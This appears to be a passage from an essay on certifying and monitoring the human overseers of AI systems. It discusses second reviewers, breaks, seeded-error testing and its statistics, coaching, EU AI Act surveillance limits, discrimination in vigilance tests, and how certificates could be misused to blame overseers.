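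Reviewers may also try less hard when they know someone else is checking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies its template for planning AI oversight to a hiring system with two designated overseers and identifies a risk that responsibility will become diffuse. This could cancel out the benefit of adding a second reviewer. If one careful reviewer working alone would catch 80 percent of errors, but each member of a pair relaxed until they caught only 55 percent, the pair would also catch about 80 percent.

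A second reviewer costs a second salary and produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5 percent of harmless requests, and one refusal is enough to block a request, the pair will block nearly 10 percent of them. Double review is therefore best reserved for actions that could do serious harm.

### Breaks, rotation and fitness tests

Other measures change the overseer's condition during the shift. The table uses illustrative assumptions to compare possible gains for an overseer who catches 80 percent of errors when alert.

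| Measure | Assumption | Gain in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the top quarter | Validity of .2, standard deviation of 5 points between people | 1.3 points |
| Hiring the top quarter | Validity of .5, same standard deviation | 3.2 points |
| Fitness test before each shift | Fatigue lowers detection by 20 points on one shift in ten, and the test stops half of those shifts | 1 point |
| Breaks or rotation | Without them, detection falls to 70 percent halfway through the shift | 5 points |
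| Second reviewer | Shared blind spot of 10 percent | 9 points |

The figure for breaks depends on how much detection would fall without them. Breaks restored performance in Mackworth's clock test but did not help Buser's baggage screeners. They should therefore help most when overseers watch a live system, where the evidence of a failure can disappear, and least when overseers review finished work.

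Rotation could also slow the loss of expertise that Mitchell and colleagues expect in people who rely on agents. An overseer who spends part of each week doing the underlying work, such as writing code or assessing claims, gets a rest from monitoring and stays in practice.

A fitness test adds little on average because few shifts are affected. The table's assumption about the test's accuracy is also generous, because many short sleepers passed the air ambulance company's test. The case for a test is stronger where one bad shift could be disastrous.

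### The number of seeded errors

The precision of an overseer's hit rate on seeded errors depends on how many they receive. For a true hit rate p and n seeded errors, the 95 percent margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a true rate of 80 percent, this is 11 points with 50 errors and 4 points with 400.

Suppose the certifying body wants at most a 5 percent chance of passing an overseer whose true detection rate is 80 percent. With 50 seeded errors, it has to set the pass mark at 45, and an overseer whose true rate is 90 percent would then fail 38 percent of the time. With 400 seeded errors, a pass mark of 334 keeps the chance of wrongly passing the first overseer below 5 percent, and the second would almost never fail.

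Collecting 400 results can take about six months. An overseer who handles 300 requests a day, 1 percent of them containing seeded errors, receives three seeded errors a day and reaches 50 results in 17 working days and 400 in 133. Over those months the overseer may improve, tire of the job or learn what seeded errors look like, and the AI system may change.

Results for a team accumulate much faster. Twenty overseers working at this rate would receive 60 seeded errors a day, enough to measure their combined hit rate to within about 10 percentage points. In a week they would receive 300, which narrows the margin to about 4.5 points. A manager could see within days whether detection had fallen after a software update or a change of rota, long before they could tell which overseers were struggling.

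### A scheme in layers

Some of what an overseer needs changes over years and some changes overnight, so it makes sense to measure the two at different times.

| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Once, before hiring | Basic abilities the job requires and, for long live watches, attention lapses averaged over several days |
| At qualification, with an expiry date | Recognition of the system's typical errors, and use of the controls that override or stop it |
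| Every shift | Recent sleep, hours awake, the overseer's own report and, where the stakes justify it, a short reaction test |
| Continuously | Hits on seeded errors, refusals of harmless requests, and the pace of work |

In the first layer, a vigilance score should count as one piece of evidence among several, not as a pass mark, because its validity is uncertain.

The certificate would come from the second layer. It might state that on a given date the person caught 45 of 50 errors typical of a particular version of the system, while working at a stated pace for a stated time. An employer could check that claim, but could hardly check a claim that someone is "vigilant".

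European baggage screeners recertify at least every three years, but an AI system can change much more often than that. AESIA advises paying special attention to training and assessment whenever the data or the model changes. A certificate could therefore expire after a fixed period or after a major update, whichever came first. If updates were too frequent for full recertification each time, overseers could take a short test on the new version's errors, and the continuous results would show whether the test had been enough.

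The daily checks should decide only who works that shift. If overseers could lose their certificate by failing a reaction test, those who were tired or unwell would have a strong reason to hide it.

Once an overseer has been tested on enough seeded errors during ordinary work, the results could be used to renew the certificate without a separate exam. Such results are closer to typical performance than those of any scheduled test. A low hit rate should lead first to a check of the rota, pace and display, any of which may be the cause, and then to retraining.

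### Coaching and recognisable errors

People will prepare for any test that leads to a job. Suppose coaching raises a person's score on a vigilance test by half a standard deviation without making them any better at the work. If a quarter of uncoached applicants meet the cut-off, 43 percent of coached applicants will. Giving every applicant free practice material would reduce this advantage.

Coaching is less of a problem when the test consists of the system's own errors, because an applicant who spends a week studying how an AI agent goes wrong has learned part of the job. But the examiner has to use fresh examples, so that candidates must recognise a kind of error rather than memorise answers.

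Overseers can also learn to recognise seeded errors during their work. If they identify a share k of them as artificial and always catch those, then

measured hit rate = k + (1 − k) × true hit rate

An overseer who catches 70 percent of real errors but recognizes 30 percent of seeded errors as tests would score 79 percent, by catching all the seeded errors they recognize and 70 percent of the rest. To limit this inflation, the employer can base seeded errors on real failures, retire them after a few uses, and compare the scores with the results of later audits. But errors based on past failures do not test whether an overseer would notice a new kind of failure.

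When real errors are very rare, overseers may mistake them for tests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and one in 100 contains a seeded error, overseers will see about a hundred artificial errors for every real one. An overseer who makes this mistake will still refuse the request, but might not report it. The system should therefore tell overseers after each refusal whether the error was artificial, as airport software does.

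### Surveillance of overseers

Continuous measurement records nearly everything an overseer does. Under the AI Act, AI systems that evaluate job candidates or monitor workers' performance are high-risk. An employer that used AI to score applicants' vigilance or rate overseers would therefore normally have to assign a competent person to oversee that system. It would also have to inform the workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A simple reaction-time test with a fixed cut-off would probably not count as AI.

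Cameras and wearable sensors raise a further legal problem. The Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Langer and colleagues point out that inferring a physical state such as fatigue is legal, but ask whether this would still be true when the fatigue is a symptom of depression. Boredom is even harder to classify. An employer might invoke the safety exception, but it would be legally safer to measure how well the overseer detects problems than to use cameras or sensors.

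Anonymous team results are enough to show whether a rota is too long or an interface is confusing. Employers could keep individual results only as long as certification requires, then delete them. They could also let overseers see their own records, so that they can correct mistakes and see where they need practice.

### Disability and discrimination

A vigilance test may exclude some groups more than others. Conditions such as ADHD and narcolepsy can affect attention, reactions tend to slow with age, and scores may differ by sex. In Waag's study, sex accounted for 4 percent of the variance in detection. If the same were true of scores on a hiring test, women would average about 0.4 standard deviations above men (assuming groups of equal size), and a cut-off that passed 25 percent of women would pass about 14 percent of men.

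Under a rule of thumb US agencies adopted in 1978, a group's pass rate is a sign of possible discrimination if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. Here it would be just over half of that rate. EU equality law generally requires an employer to justify such a test as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The employer must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants.

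Safety is a legitimate aim, but an employer would struggle to show that a general vigilance test is necessary while there is no evidence that it predicts how well people oversee AI. A speed score would be especially hard to defend if overseers could take as long as they liked to review each output. A test made from the AI system's own errors is easier to justify because it samples the work itself.

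Many adjustments to the job would be simple. Someone whose attention fades early could work shorter watches, or spend more time reviewing finished outputs and less on live monitoring. The test should then match the adjusted job, so a person who will never watch for more than 20 minutes at a time doesn't need to pass a two-hour test.

### Blame

Even a fair and accurate certificate could be misused after an accident. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures caused by designers or organisations, and that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A certificate might make this worse, because a company could claim that it had provided a qualified overseer who then failed.

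The arithmetic does not support that defence. If an AI system proposes 1,000 harmful actions a year and its overseers catch 80 percent of them, as their certificates state, they will miss 200. The company knew this when it deployed the system, so it can't treat each miss as a surprising lapse by an individual.

Some official guidance nonetheless encourages companies to focus on the individual overseer. Article 14 requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias. AESIA interprets this as a way to make people aware that those who interact with the system bear final responsibility for a prediction or decision. The article does not assign final responsibility to them, and its main duty falls on the system's makers.

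One protection would be to certify the post as well as the person. Gaube and colleagues list conditions for successful oversight, and several are outside the overseer's control, such as whether relevant information arrives in time and whether there is a workable way to intervene. An auditor could check these, along with the number of requests per hour, the length of the watch and whether the overseer has the authority to stop the system without a manager's permission. The overseer's certificate would be valid only in a post that met the conditions under which they had passed. If a company doubled the pace or removed the breaks, the certificate would lapse, and the company would be responsible for what the overseer missed.
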